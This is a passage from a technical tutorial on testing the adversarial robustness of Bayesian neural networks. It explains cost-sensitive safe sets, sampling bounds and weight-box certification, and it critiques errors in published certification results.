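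Costs can also differ from one input to the next. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment of $x$ dollars costs $x$, and approving a legitimate one earns $0.02x$. Refusing is then better when the probability of fraud exceeds

$$\frac{20 + 0.02x}{40 + 1.02x}.$$

The bank refuses a payment when the probability of fraud is above about 0.40 for a payment of $10, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000. If an attack lowers this probability from 0.20 to 0.10, the bank still approves the $10 payment and refuses the $1,000 payment, but it approves the $100 payment that it would otherwise have refused. A test set for such a system therefore has to record the payment amount with each input.

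Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. The cost matrix supplied with a set of German credit records assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the other outcomes. The 1 is a profit the bank failed to make, but the matrix omits that profit when a good customer repays. The omission doesn't change the lending decision, because the bank should still lend when the probability of default is below 1/6, but it makes the totals wrong. Elkan compares four customers, one for each combination of decision and outcome, with four who all receive loans and repay them. The bank's assets differ by 8, but the matrix gives a difference of 6. The error matters if the tester wants to report how much an attack costs as well as how often it changes a decision.

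### Adding an option to abstain

Many systems can refer a doubtful case to a person. Suppose a referral has a loss of 0.2, a wrong classification has a loss of 1, and a correct one has a loss of 0. The expected loss of choosing the most probable class is one minus that class's probability, so the system should refer the case when that probability is below 0.8.

When the top-class probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the expected loss of answering rises from 0.05 to 0.40, so the system now refers the case instead of answering. Under plain 0–1 loss, the same fall did not change the action.

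Adding a referral option can also remove reversals. With the unequal pneumonia losses and a loss of 0.2 for referral, not treating is best when $10p < 0.2$, or $p < 0.02$. Treating is best when $1-p < 0.2$, or $p > 0.8$. Between these values the system refers the patient. The table shows how five changes in $p$ affect the action under three loss functions.

| Change in $p$ | 0–1 loss | Miss 10, false alarm 1 | Same, with referral at 0.2 |
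|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.12 | no treatment | treat | refer |
| 0.10 to 0.08 | no treatment | treat, then no treatment | refer |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | no treatment | no treatment, then treat | refer |
| 0.95 to 0.60 | treat | treat | treat, then refer |
| 0.03 to 0.01 | no treatment | no treatment | refer, then no treatment |

The model and the attacks are the same in all three columns, so a robustness figure measured under one loss can be badly wrong for a system that uses another.

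The tester also has to decide whether a referral counts as a failure. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) mentions detecting adversarial inputs and rejecting uncertain predictions as an advantage of probabilistic models. If referral is meant to catch altered X-rays, it belongs in the safe set. But an adversary may want to flood the radiologists with referrals, in which case only the original action should count as safe.

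### Writing the safe set

Wicker and colleagues write $S$ as a set of linear constraints,

$$S = \{y : C_S\,y + d_S \ge 0\},$$

where $y$ is the output, $C_S$ is a matrix and $d_S$ a vector. Each row is one condition, and an output is safe if it meets all of them. For a decision, $y$ is the vector of averaged class probabilities, and each row compares the safe action with one rival. The coefficients are the differences between the two actions' costs.

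In the pneumonia example, write $p_h$ for the probability that the patient is healthy and $p_s$ for the probability of pneumonia. The safe set for "treat" has two rows:

$$-p_h + 10p_s \ge 0, \qquad -p_h + 0.2 \ge 0.$$

The first requires treating to be at least as good as not treating, and the second requires it to be at least as good as referring. If the tester accepts either treatment or referral, the single row $10p_s - 0.2 \ge 0$ is enough. All these conditions allow ties, so the plan should either state how the software breaks a tie or require a small positive margin.

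A constraint that compares two classes must have both coefficients in the same row. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong class, Wicker and colleagues describe a matrix with −1 and 1 on the diagonal. Taken literally, this puts the coefficients in separate rows, which limits each class's score individually instead of comparing the two.

The tester must also apply the constraints to the average of the softmax probabilities, not the average of the logits (the raw scores that go into the softmax). Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) stress in *Make Sure You're Unsure* that this is necessary because a Bayesian network predicts by averaging probabilities. The two averages can favour different classes. Suppose that in a two-class problem, one network's logit for class 1 is 10 higher than its logit for class 2, and in two other networks it is 2 lower. The average logit is then 2 higher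 for class 1. But the networks give class 1 probabilities of about 1.00, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.41, so the Bayes decision under 0–1 loss is class 2.

For numerical outputs, $S$ is usually a tolerance around a target. If $y$ is the Bayes decision under the stated loss, $t$ is the target, and errors up to $\delta$ are acceptable, the two rows are $y - t + \delta \ge 0$ and $t + \delta - y \ge 0$. The tolerance need not be symmetric. For example, one model that Wicker and colleagues tested predicts the compressive strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. Overestimating strength is usually more dangerous than underestimating it, so a tester might accept predictions from 34 to 42 when the true strength is 40.

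Costs can also determine which errors $S$ rules out. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduces a cost matrix for changes that an adversary causes, and calls an example robust if no change with a positive cost is possible. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) likewise counts only changes with a positive cost. These costs determine which changed answers count as failures, while the costs in the Bayes decision determine the answer itself, so a test plan may need both.

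### Choosing the perturbation set

Wicker says $T$ should ideally contain every input that people would perceive as similar to the original, but notes that there is rarely a tidy formula for this. A norm ball is the usual substitute, and its type and size should depend on the application. For images, Wicker suggests limiting the change in each colour value to a few steps out of 255. For a robot, the radius of an $\ell_2$ ball can match the expected error of its position sensors. The $\ell_0$ distance, which counts the changed coordinates, better matches the effect of a sticker on a photograph.

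Many methods need $T$ to be a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. A box also makes it easy to record what an adversary cannot change. If a loan applicant can misstate their income but not the repayment history that the bank holds, the lower and upper limits for repayment history are equal. When $T$ has another shape, the tester can enclose it in a box. A proof for the box also covers $T$, but if the proof fails, $T$ may still be safe.

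$T$ and $S$ have to fit together. A fixed tolerance makes sense if the amount of water in a concrete mix was measured wrongly, because the true strength is the same for every input in $T$. If someone actually added water, the true strength changed too, and a model that kept its prediction constant would be wrong.

When the disturbance is random noise, a worst-case requirement may be too strict. Berrada and colleagues allow a set of noise distributions in place of a set of inputs, and require the average output to be acceptable under each distribution. A norm ball is the special case in which each distribution puts all its probability on one input.

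The tester can also search for the largest radius that passes. Wicker and colleagues did this for the concrete model, requiring $P_{\text{safe}}$ to exceed 0.7. They could typically prove that the model passed at a radius of about 0.03 and failed at about 0.06, but they could not prove either result for radii in between.

### Staying uncertain on unfamiliar inputs

Some inputs belong to none of the model's classes, so there is no correct class to put in $S$. The tester can instead require that every averaged class probability stay at or below a limit $\tau$. This gives one row per class, $\tau - p_i \ge 0$.

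Wicker and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier given pictures of clothing, with $\tau$ set to 0.4. They proved that no adversary could force a confident answer up to an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they had no guarantee at 0.10. For the two-class road-sign model they used 0.55, since the larger of two probabilities is never below 0.5. They proved that this model stayed uncertain on 398 of 400 images of random noise, 8 of 10 nonsense signs and 9 of 10 foreign signs.

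The results on real and invented signs come from very small samples, but the signs are closer than random noise to what a car might encounter. In the 2024 version, Wicker and colleagues report that approximate posteriors can be provably uncertain on noise without being provably uncertain on more structured images. A plan should therefore specify unfamiliar inputs that the system is likely to receive.

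For the X-ray classifier, they set the limit at 0.8 and called it arbitrary. The limit can instead be chosen from the cost of a referral. Under 0–1 loss, a system with referral cost $c$ refers a case when every class probability is below $1-c$, so a limit of 0.8 corresponds to a cost of 0.2. When different errors have different costs, a single limit no longer works for all classes. In the pneumonia example, a patient with $p = 0.10$ has a 0.90 probability of being healthy. This is above the 0.8 limit, but referral is still the best action.

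### An unchanged decision and a correct decision

A stability test checks whether the decision at every input in $T$ matches the decision at the original input, while a correctness test checks whether it matches the truth. Both tests use the same $T$, and their safe sets differ only when the original decision was wrong. A classifier that labels every photograph "speed limit" passes any stability test, so the tester should report accuracy on unattacked inputs alongside stability.

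Unlike correctness tests, stability tests need no labels, so the tester can run them on the inputs a system receives in use. Correctness tests also mix two kinds of failure, wrong predictions and failed proofs. Wicker and colleagues proved that the road-sign model classified about 54% of 250 test images correctly throughout $T$. If these images were typical of the test set, on which the model was 72% accurate, it was already wrong on about 28% of them, and on the other 18% it was right but the proof failed. A stability test might have certified some of the misclassified images as well.

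Unequal costs make correctness harder to define. A system that treats a patient at $p = 0.12$ makes the best decision available, but if its probabilities are accurate, 88% of such patients are healthy. A safe set based on the true diagnosis would count every treatment of a healthy patient as a failure, even without an attack. The average cost with and without the attack is more informative here than a failure rate. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* uses a measure of this kind called robust cost, which is the total cost of the adversarial examples divided by the number of examples from classes where a mistake has a cost.

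### What a test plan must state

- Whether the system averages its networks, draws one, or publishes probabilities for others to use, and which measure follows from that.
- Which approximate posterior the system uses, and how many sampled networks it averages for each answer.
- The available actions, including referral, with the cost of each action for each true outcome and the rule for breaking ties.
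- Which parts of the input an adversary can change and by how much, and whether the true answer stays the same throughout $T$.
- The constraints that define $S$, and whether they apply to single networks or to the average.
- Whether $S$ refers to the original decision or to the truth, and whether a referral counts as safe.
- Which familiar and unfamiliar inputs the test covers, and which of them have labels.
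- The required value of $P_{\text{safe}}$, or the largest acceptable distance, if the test uses one of those measures.
- How the report will record cases in which the tester finds neither a successful attack nor a proof of safety.

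## Measuring what share of the posterior is robust

$P_{\text{safe}}$, the share of the posterior that belongs to safe networks, is impossible to compute exactly for a network of useful size. The safe weights form an irregular region in thousands of dimensions, and checking even one network can take a very long time. A tester can instead estimate this share by checking a sample of networks, or find boxes of weights that are provably safe and add up their probabilities.

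### Estimating the share from sampled networks

The procedure of Cardelli and colleagues treats each draw from the posterior as one trial:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior, which gives an ordinary network.
2. Check that network over all of $T$.
3. Record a pass if its output stays in $S$ everywhere, and a fail otherwise.
4. Repeat with new draws, and report the share of passes.

Each trial passes with probability $P_{\text{safe}}$, so the share of passes $\hat p$ approaches $P_{\text{safe}}$ as the number of networks $N$ grows. To work out how many networks are enough, write $\theta$ for the largest acceptable error ($\epsilon$ already stands for the radius of $T$) and $\delta$ for the acceptable probability of a larger one. Let $Z$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For any $s > 0$, Markov's inequality and the independence of the trials give

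$$\Pr(\hat p - P_{\text{safe}} \ge \theta) \ \le\ e^{-sN\theta}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(Z - P_{\text{safe}})}\big]\Big)^N \ \le\ e^{-sN\theta + Ns^2/8}.$$

The last step is Hoeffding's lemma, which says that the expectation is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ for any variable confined to an interval of length 1. The right-hand side is smallest at $s = 4\theta$, where it equals $e^{-2N\theta^2}$. Errors in the other direction have the same bound, so the probability of an error larger than $\theta$ is at most $2e^{-2N\theta^2}$. Setting this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives

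$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\theta^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence, $N$ is $\ln(200)/0.005$, or 1,060 networks.

The formula contains neither the number of weights nor the size of $T$, so a large network needs no more samples than a small one, although each check takes longer. Wicker and colleagues object that a statistical estimate may not be good enough for safety-critical uses, because it can be wrong with probability $\delta$. But a tester can make $\delta$ negligible, since reducing it from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises $N$ only from 1,060 to 4,284. The margin of error $\theta$ is harder to reduce, because halving it quadruples $N$.

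Cardelli and colleagues set both $\theta$ and $\delta$ to 0.075, which requires 292 networks. Their software can stop earlier when the share is close to 0 or 1, because the estimate then varies less from sample to sample. If the results so far place the share above 0.9, 181 networks are enough.

The calculation is simpler if every sampled network passes. When $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.98 or lower, the probability that 228 sampled networks all pass is at most $0.98^{228}$, just under 0.01. A tester who decides in advance to check 228 networks and sees no failure can therefore conclude with 99% confidence that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is above 0.98.

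The formula assumes independent draws. A Gaussian approximation to the posterior provides them, but successive networks from a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain resemble each other, so 1,060 of them carry less information than 1,060 independent draws. If the deployed system stores a few hundred networks from such a chain and averages their predictions, the tester can check every network instead of using the formula, because the stored networks are the whole approximate posterior.

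The confidence level also applies to one input at a time. With $\delta = 0.075$, about four estimates in a set of 50 images could miss by more than $\theta$. To cover 1,000 inputs with a total error probability of 0.01, the tester can set $\delta$ to 0.00001 for each input, which raises $N$ to 2,442. The tester can use the same 2,442 networks for every input, because the chance of any error is at most the sum of the individual chances, even if the errors are related.

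Cardelli and colleagues used the procedure to compare three approximations to the posterior on images of the digits 1 and 7: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference, and Monte Carlo dropout, which samples networks by randomly switching off some neurons. As the researchers widened $T$ or allowed less change in the output, the estimated robustness fell gradually for the first two. For dropout it dropped abruptly from 1 to 0, so nearly all the sampled networks passed or failed together. $P_{\text{safe}}$ therefore depends heavily on the approximation, even though the three methods had similar accuracy.

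### A failed attack leaves the question open

Step 2 is the hard part of the procedure. For the images of 1 and 7, Cardelli and colleagues used a method that finds the inputs in $T$ with the lowest and highest output, so each pass was proven. This method was so slow that they let only a small patch of each image vary. For the full set of digits and for road signs, they replaced the proof with attacks that follow the network's gradient towards inputs where the network is less confident.

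When such an attack succeeds, the tester has an input that defeats the network, so the fail is certain, but a failed attack may have missed a harmful input. Locus Lab (2019), a machine learning research group, cites seven papers in which stronger attacks got around published defences, and says that the vast majority of defences without a proof have fallen short in this way.

Every safe network survives every attack, but some unsafe networks survive too, so the share that survives is at least $P_{\text{safe}}$, apart from sampling error. A weak attack therefore makes the model look safer than it is. The estimates for the full digits and road signs are upper estimates of this kind. Drawing more networks doesn't remove this bias, because it only measures the share that survives that attack more precisely.

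Fast proof methods err in the opposite direction, because they never pass an unsafe network but fail to pass some safe ones. The share they pass is therefore a lower estimate. If a tester runs an attack and a proof method on the same 1,060 networks, the attack might defeat 106 and the proof method might pass 742, leaving 212 undecided. The share proved safe is then 0.70, and the share that survives the attack is 0.90. Allowing 0.05 for sampling error at each end, $P_{\text{safe}}$ lies between 0.65 and 0.95 with 99% confidence. Most of this range comes from the 212 undecided networks, so a better attack or proof method would narrow it more than further sampling.

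### Proving that a whole box of weights is safe

Wicker and colleagues avoid sampling error by proving results about sets of networks. Each set is a box that gives every weight a lower and an upper limit. If every network in a box is safe, the posterior probability of that box counts towards $P_{\text{safe}}$. The probabilities of safe boxes that do not overlap add up to a certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

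The method draws weights from the posterior and builds a box around them. The box's half-width for each weight is a fixed multiple of that weight's posterior standard deviation. Interval bound propagation then computes, layer by layer, limits on the output that hold for every input in $T$ and every set of weights in the box. The weights are fixed in an ordinary network, but here they vary along with the inputs, so each term in a layer's weighted sum is a product of two uncertain numbers. The lowest and highest values of this product occur when both numbers are at one of their limits, so it is enough to compute the four products of these limits and take the smallest and largest.

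For example, take a network that multiplies its input by a weight $w_1$, replaces a negative result with zero, multiplies by a second weight $w_2$ and adds a bias $b$. Suppose the input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, $w_1$ between 0.8 and 1.2, $w_2$ between −0.5 and 1, and $b$ between −0.1 and 0.1.

- The first product lies between 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. It is never negative, so the next step leaves it unchanged.
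- The four products with $w_2$ are −0.36, −0.66, 0.72 and 1.32, so the second product lies between −0.66 and 1.32.
- Adding the bias gives an output between −0.76 and 1.42.

If $S$ contains all outputs from −1 to 1.5, every network in this box is safe for every input in $T$.

If the limits had extended beyond $S$, the box might still have been safe, because interval propagation usually overestimates the range. It doesn't account for the fact that different neurons receive the same input. For example, if two neurons both output $x$ and the last layer subtracts one from the other, the true output is always 0. But when $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, interval propagation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These overestimates grow from layer to layer.

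Linear bound propagation is usually tighter, at a higher cost. Instead of two numbers per neuron, it keeps a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the inputs and weights. The products need special treatment because they are not linear. If a weight $W$ is at least $W^L$ and a neuron's output $z$ is at least $z^L$, then $(W - W^L)(z - z^L) \ge 0$, and multiplying out gives

$$Wz \ \ge\ W^L z + W z^L - W^L z^L.$$

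The right-hand side is linear in $W$ and $z$, so we can propagate it to the next layer. A similar inequality gives the upper bound.

Once a box has passed, its posterior probability is easy to compute for a Gaussian posterior with independent weights. If weight $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and the box limits it to the interval from $l_j$ to $u_j$, the probability is

$$P(\text{box}) = \prod_j \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right],$$

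where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Boxes around random draws can overlap, and adding their probabilities would count the overlap twice. Wicker and colleagues correct for this with Bonferroni's inequalities. The simplest version adds all the box probabilities and subtracts the probability of every pairwise overlap, which is easy to compute because the overlap of two boxes is also a box. The result is never higher than the true probability of the combined region. The formula in their appendix has its signs reversed, so implementations should use the standard inequality instead.

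Unsafe boxes give an upper bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. To find them, the software attacks the network at the centre of a box. If it finds a harmful input, it holds that input fixed and propagates only the ranges of the weights. If all the resulting outputs lie outside $S$, this proves that the input is harmful for every network in the box. One minus the total probability of such boxes is an upper bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

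When the posterior is a finite list of $n$ sampled networks, each box shrinks to a single point. Each network has probability $1/n$, the boxes don't overlap, and the method reduces to checking the networks one by one.

### A box loses probability with every weight

For a Gaussian posterior, the product in the formula for $P(\text{box})$ is very small when the network has many weights. An interval of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean contains 98.8% of one weight's probability. For 1,000 independent weights, the box contains $0.98758^{1000}$ of the posterior, or about four millionths. A network drawn from the posterior typically has about 12 weights outside their intervals, and one is enough to put the network outside the box.

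The table shows the share of the posterior in the best possible box of each size, which is the one centred on the mean.

| Half-width in standard deviations | 1 weight | 1,000 weights | 100,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 98.8% | 0.0004% | effectively 0 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 6.7% | effectively 0 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 93.9% | 0.2% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

Adding more boxes is a poor way to raise the lower bound. With 1,000 weights and a half-width of 2.5, a lower bound of 0.98 would take more than 260,000 boxes, even if each held as much probability as the central one and none overlapped. Wicker and colleagues state that the number of samples has to grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* argues that, for boxes of fixed size, it has to grow exponentially with the number of weights, and the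 calculation above supports this. Widening the boxes is much more effective, but wider boxes are harder to prove safe because the limits on the output loosen as the width grows.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance study

The largest published set of $P_{\text{safe}}$ results is for a system that tells an aircraft how to turn when another approaches. Its five advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Wicker and colleagues trained 40 Bayesian networks, each for a different part of the problem, and divided the whole input space into 1.8 million regions. In each region, $S$ was the set of outputs in which the correct advisory had the highest probability. They called a region safe if they could prove that $P_{\text{safe}}$ was above 0.98, and unsafe if they could prove it was below 0.05.

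The researchers report that about 74% of the regions were certified safe, 21% unsafe, and 6% undecided. These figures are rounded because some totals in their table do not match their parts. The system's accuracy was 92%, and the researchers conclude that roughly 18% of its decisions, the difference between 92% and 74%, were correct but not robust. That 18% includes undecided regions, where the system may be robust. If the accuracy figure applies to the same regions, the system was correct but certified unsafe in at least 12% of them.

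Nearly 80% of the regions where the correct advisory was "clear of conflict" or a weak turn were certified safe. For strong turns, only a little over half were certified safe, and more than a third were certified unsafe. The researchers suspect that the cause is a shortage of training examples for strong turns, and suggest collecting more. A map like this shows where a system fails, which a single accuracy figure cannot do. But some failures are to be expected where the correct advisory changes from one region to the next, because a network whose own boundary is slightly off will fail in the regions along that border. An "unsafe" label also means that nearly every sampled network fails somewhere in the region, which does not by itself make the averaged decision wrong.

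A larger problem with these figures is that, by the paper's own formula, the stated settings can't prove that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is above 0.98 or below 0.05. The study used five boxes per region, with a half-width of 2.5 standard deviations, and networks with 125 hidden neurons. With four inputs and five outputs, such a network would have 1,255 weights and biases, although the paper's introduction puts the number at about 5,000. Even with 1,255, the best box contains less than two ten-millionths of a Gaussian posterior, and five boxes together contain less than a millionth. The safe boxes would have to contain more than 98% of the posterior to prove the first bound, and the unsafe boxes more than 95% to prove the second. The paper's appendix does not explain the discrepancy.

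The concrete-strength model described earlier has the same problem. It has 8 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and about 1,000 weights, and its certificates use ten boxes with a half-width of 2 standard deviations. Together the boxes contain less than $10^{-19}$ of the posterior, but the reported certificates require them to contain more than 0.7. The bounds on the averaged output use the same box probabilities, so they may have the same problem.

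Some evidence suggests that the reported bounds are not wildly wrong. For a digit classifier, Wicker and colleagues also searched for the radius at which attacks brought a sampled estimate of $P_{\text{safe}}$ below 0.5, and it fell between the radius they had certified as robust and the one they had certified as not robust. This agreement does not prove that the bounds are correct, so until someone reproduces the calculation, it is safer to treat the collision-avoidance percentages as reported results than as certificates. The 2024 version of the paper does not settle the matter because it describes a different collision-avoidance experiment.

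### An error in earlier code, and boxes that grow

In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio found an error in the code for the 2020 paper by Wicker and colleagues. The correct calculation multiplies the probabilities across the weights of each box and then adds up the results for all the boxes. The code first combined the intervals from all the boxes for each weight, and then multiplied across the weights.

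For example, suppose a model has two weights. One safe box limits both weights to between 0 and 1, another limits both to between 1 and 2, and each weight has probability 0.3 of falling in each interval. The two boxes have a total probability of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The code would compute 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which includes two unchecked squares where one weight is below 1 and the other is above it. With thousands of weights, nearly all of the computed probability can come from such combinations.

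Batten and colleagues stress that the method is correct and only the implementation overstated the results. It is unclear whether the collision-avoidance study used the same calculation. Even if it did, the error would not fully account for the study's figures. With five random boxes of the stated size and 1,255 weights, the faulty calculation would typically give about 0.1, far below 0.98.

They improve on this by letting each box grow. They draw a network, prove that a small box around it is safe, then try boxes two, three and more times as wide until the proof fails, and keep the last one that passed. Given the same draws and initial size, the resulting bound is never lower than with fixed-size boxes. Growing the boxes also removes the need to guess a good width in advance, which helps because the right width differs from one image to another.

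A second version uses the network's gradient to decide which sides of the box to extend further. If changing a weight in one direction moves the output away from the edge of $S$ and changing it in the other moves it closer, the box grows more in the first direction. Small changes to weights that feed neurons switched off for the input have no effect, so the box can extend further both ways for those weights. On one image, this raised the certified lower bound from 36.5% to 97.8%. However, the gradient is reliable only near the drawn network, and if the box stretches too far in the favoured directions, the proof can fail sooner than with uniform growth.

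The table gives the average certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ for some of the networks. All three methods had the same budget of bound calculations, and the fixed-size method used the corrected code and a carefully tuned width.

| Network | Radius of $T$ | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
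| Digits, 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small colour photographs | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The improvement is large for networks with one hidden layer and small or absent for the larger networks with two hidden layers. For the colour photographs, the listed radius is 0, so $T$ contains only the original image. That row therefore measures how robust the correct answer is to changes in the weights, not to an adversary's changes to the image.

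The method works on the first network, which has about 100,000 weights, because the posterior is extremely narrow, with standard deviations of around 0.00001. A box that extends five standard deviations each way holds 94% of the posterior but allows each weight to move by only 0.00005. The sampled networks are then almost identical, and certifying them is not much harder than certifying one ordinary network. The paper also reports tests on two networks with standard deviations about a hundred times larger, including the one with two layers of 50. A report that gives a certified $P_{\text{safe}}$ should also state how wide the posterior is, since a model can score well by having hardly any uncertainty in its weights.

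With so many weights, a box also goes from holding almost none of the posterior to holding almost all of it over a short range of widths, as the earlier table shows. This probably helps explain why results for single images are often extreme. For the network with one layer of 256, 89% of correctly classified images had a certified value above 99.9% or below 0.1%, so the averages in the table mostly reflect how many images passed.

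Batten and colleagues compared their bounds with estimates from sampling and found a gap for most networks. They drew 50 networks per estimate and checked each with interval propagation, so the estimates tend to be too low. With 50 draws, the estimate for a single image can also be off by up to 0.19 at 95% confidence. Still, the gap suggests that the certified bounds miss much of the safe posterior. For large networks with wide posteriors, sampling with a proof for each network is currently more informative, because the number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of weights.

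### Attacking 100 networks one by one

In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) used the sampling approach to compare four priors. Their new priors divide a shared amount of variance unevenly among the weights that enter a neuron, so that most weights end up near zero. They trained small networks, with 16 hidden neurons, to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 measurements, and sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

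They then attacked each of 100 sampled networks with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that increases the network's error. By "safety" they mean that the attack does not change the label predicted by that network. Because each attack is tailored to one network and judged only by that network's output, the results do not show whether an attack could change the decision of a system that averages all 100.

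They call an outcome safe if no sampled network changed its label, unsafe if every network did, and partially safe otherwise.

| Prior | Safe | Partially safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 58.3% | 27.0% | 14.7% |
| Horseshoe (an established prior that also shrinks weights) | 58.3% | 39.5% | 2.2% |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 62.7% | 34.0% | 3.3% |
| Dirichlet Student's t | 76.1% | 21.1% | 2.9% |

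The Dirichlet Student's t prior clearly has the most safe outcomes. All three shrinking priors have far fewer unsafe outcomes than the Gaussian, with little difference among them. This comparison is informative as long as the attack is equally effective against all four priors. However, the "safe" column is a loose upper estimate, because a single gradient step is among the weakest attacks and stronger ones take many steps. The number of networks sampled also limits how much a "safe" result can show. Even with a perfect attack and independent draws, if 100 networks in a row passed, up to about 3% of the posterior could still be unsafe, at 95% confidence. The precision of the percentages is also uncertain, because the caption of the results table gives the number of samples as 4,000, while the text says 100.

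With 30 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, the networks are small enough that a proof method could probably determine whether most of the sampled networks are robust. Running it alongside a stronger attack would give lower and upper estimates of $P_{\text{safe}}$ for each prior.

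## Certifying the decision

A system that averages its networks' predictions acts on the posterior predictive distribution, so a certificate for its decision must bound the averaged probabilities at every input in $T$. Counting the networks that pass and fail is not enough, because the count doesn't measure how far each network is from the threshold.

Finding the exact lowest value of the average over $T$ is usually too slow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that exact verification is NP-hard even for one ordinary network, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Most methods therefore compute a limit that is guaranteed to hold but may be loose.

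### A bound from boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues use the same kind of weight boxes as in their bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, but they no longer sort the boxes into safe and unsafe ones. Let $J_1, \dots, J_k$ be boxes that do not overlap, and let $P(J_i)$ be the posterior probability, or mass, of box $i$. Write $p_c(x, w)$ for the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to class $c$ at input $x$. The averaged probability is a sum over the boxes plus a remainder $R$ for the weights outside them:

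$$\mathbb{E}_w[p_c(x,w)] = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \int_{J_i} p_c(x,w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw + \int_{R} p_c(x,w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

Let $m_i$ be the lowest value of $p_c$ over all inputs in $T$ and all weights in box $i$. The integral over that box is then at least $P(J_i)\,m_i$. Nothing is known about the networks in the remainder, so the bound assumes the worst possible value for them, a probability of 0. For every $x$ in $T$,

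$$\mathbb{E}_w[p_c(x,w)] \ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(J_i)\,m_i + 0 \cdot \Big(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(J_i)\Big).$$

The upper bound uses the highest value in each box and a probability of 1 for the remainder. In practice the exact $m_i$ is unavailable, so the software uses a lower limit from interval or linear propagation, which keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

Suppose there are two classes and two boxes, with masses 0.5 and 0.3, and the worst-case probabilities of the true class are 0.9 and 0.7. The lower bound on the averaged probability is

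$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.66.$$

Both boxes are safe, so the lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. This bound is above one half, so it certifies the decision under 0–1 loss. The table shows what happens when the worst cases change.

| Worst-case probabilities in the two boxes | Lower bound on the average | Lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.8 |
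| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the second box no longer passes. The bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ loses that box's entire mass of 0.3, but the bound on the average falls by only 0.09, and the decision is still certified. In the third row, both boxes barely pass. The bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ is as high as in the first row, but the average might be as low as 0.44, so there is no certificate.

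The upper and lower bounds always differ by at least the uncovered mass, which is 0.2 here. If the boxes cover less than half of the posterior mass, this method can't certify any decision, because the lower bound for the true class is below one half and the upper bound for every rival is above one half. This severely limits the method for large networks, because a box of fixed width contains less of the posterior mass with each added weight.

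The bound is also computed with a separate worst input for each box, which is why it gives only 0.2 in example A instead of the true value, 0.667. The software can tighten the bound by splitting $T$ into pieces, computing a bound for each piece and keeping the lowest. With three pieces of one input each, example A gives exactly 0.667. Wicker and colleagues mention this method, known as branch and bound, but warn that it sharply increases computing time. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would create $2^{784}$ pieces, so the software can split only a few ranges.

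Numerical predictions are harder to certify. Wicker and colleagues state that the same formula bounds the average output, which is the Bayes decision under squared loss. But a Gaussian posterior always leaves some mass outside a finite set of boxes, and the network's output may have no lower limit. If it has none, the formula's lower bound is minus infinity, however small the uncovered mass. The bound is finite only if the network's last layer limits its output or the boxes cover the whole posterior.

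Under absolute loss the decision is the median, which avoids this problem. The software sorts the boxes by their lowest output, puts the uncovered mass before all of them, and adds up the masses until the total reaches one half. The lowest output of the last box added is a lower bound on the median of the networks' outputs, whatever the uncovered networks output. For example, if the uncovered mass is 0.2, a box of mass 0.3 has a lowest output of 2, and a box of mass 0.5 has a lowest output of 4, then the median is at least 2.

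### From class bounds to a decision

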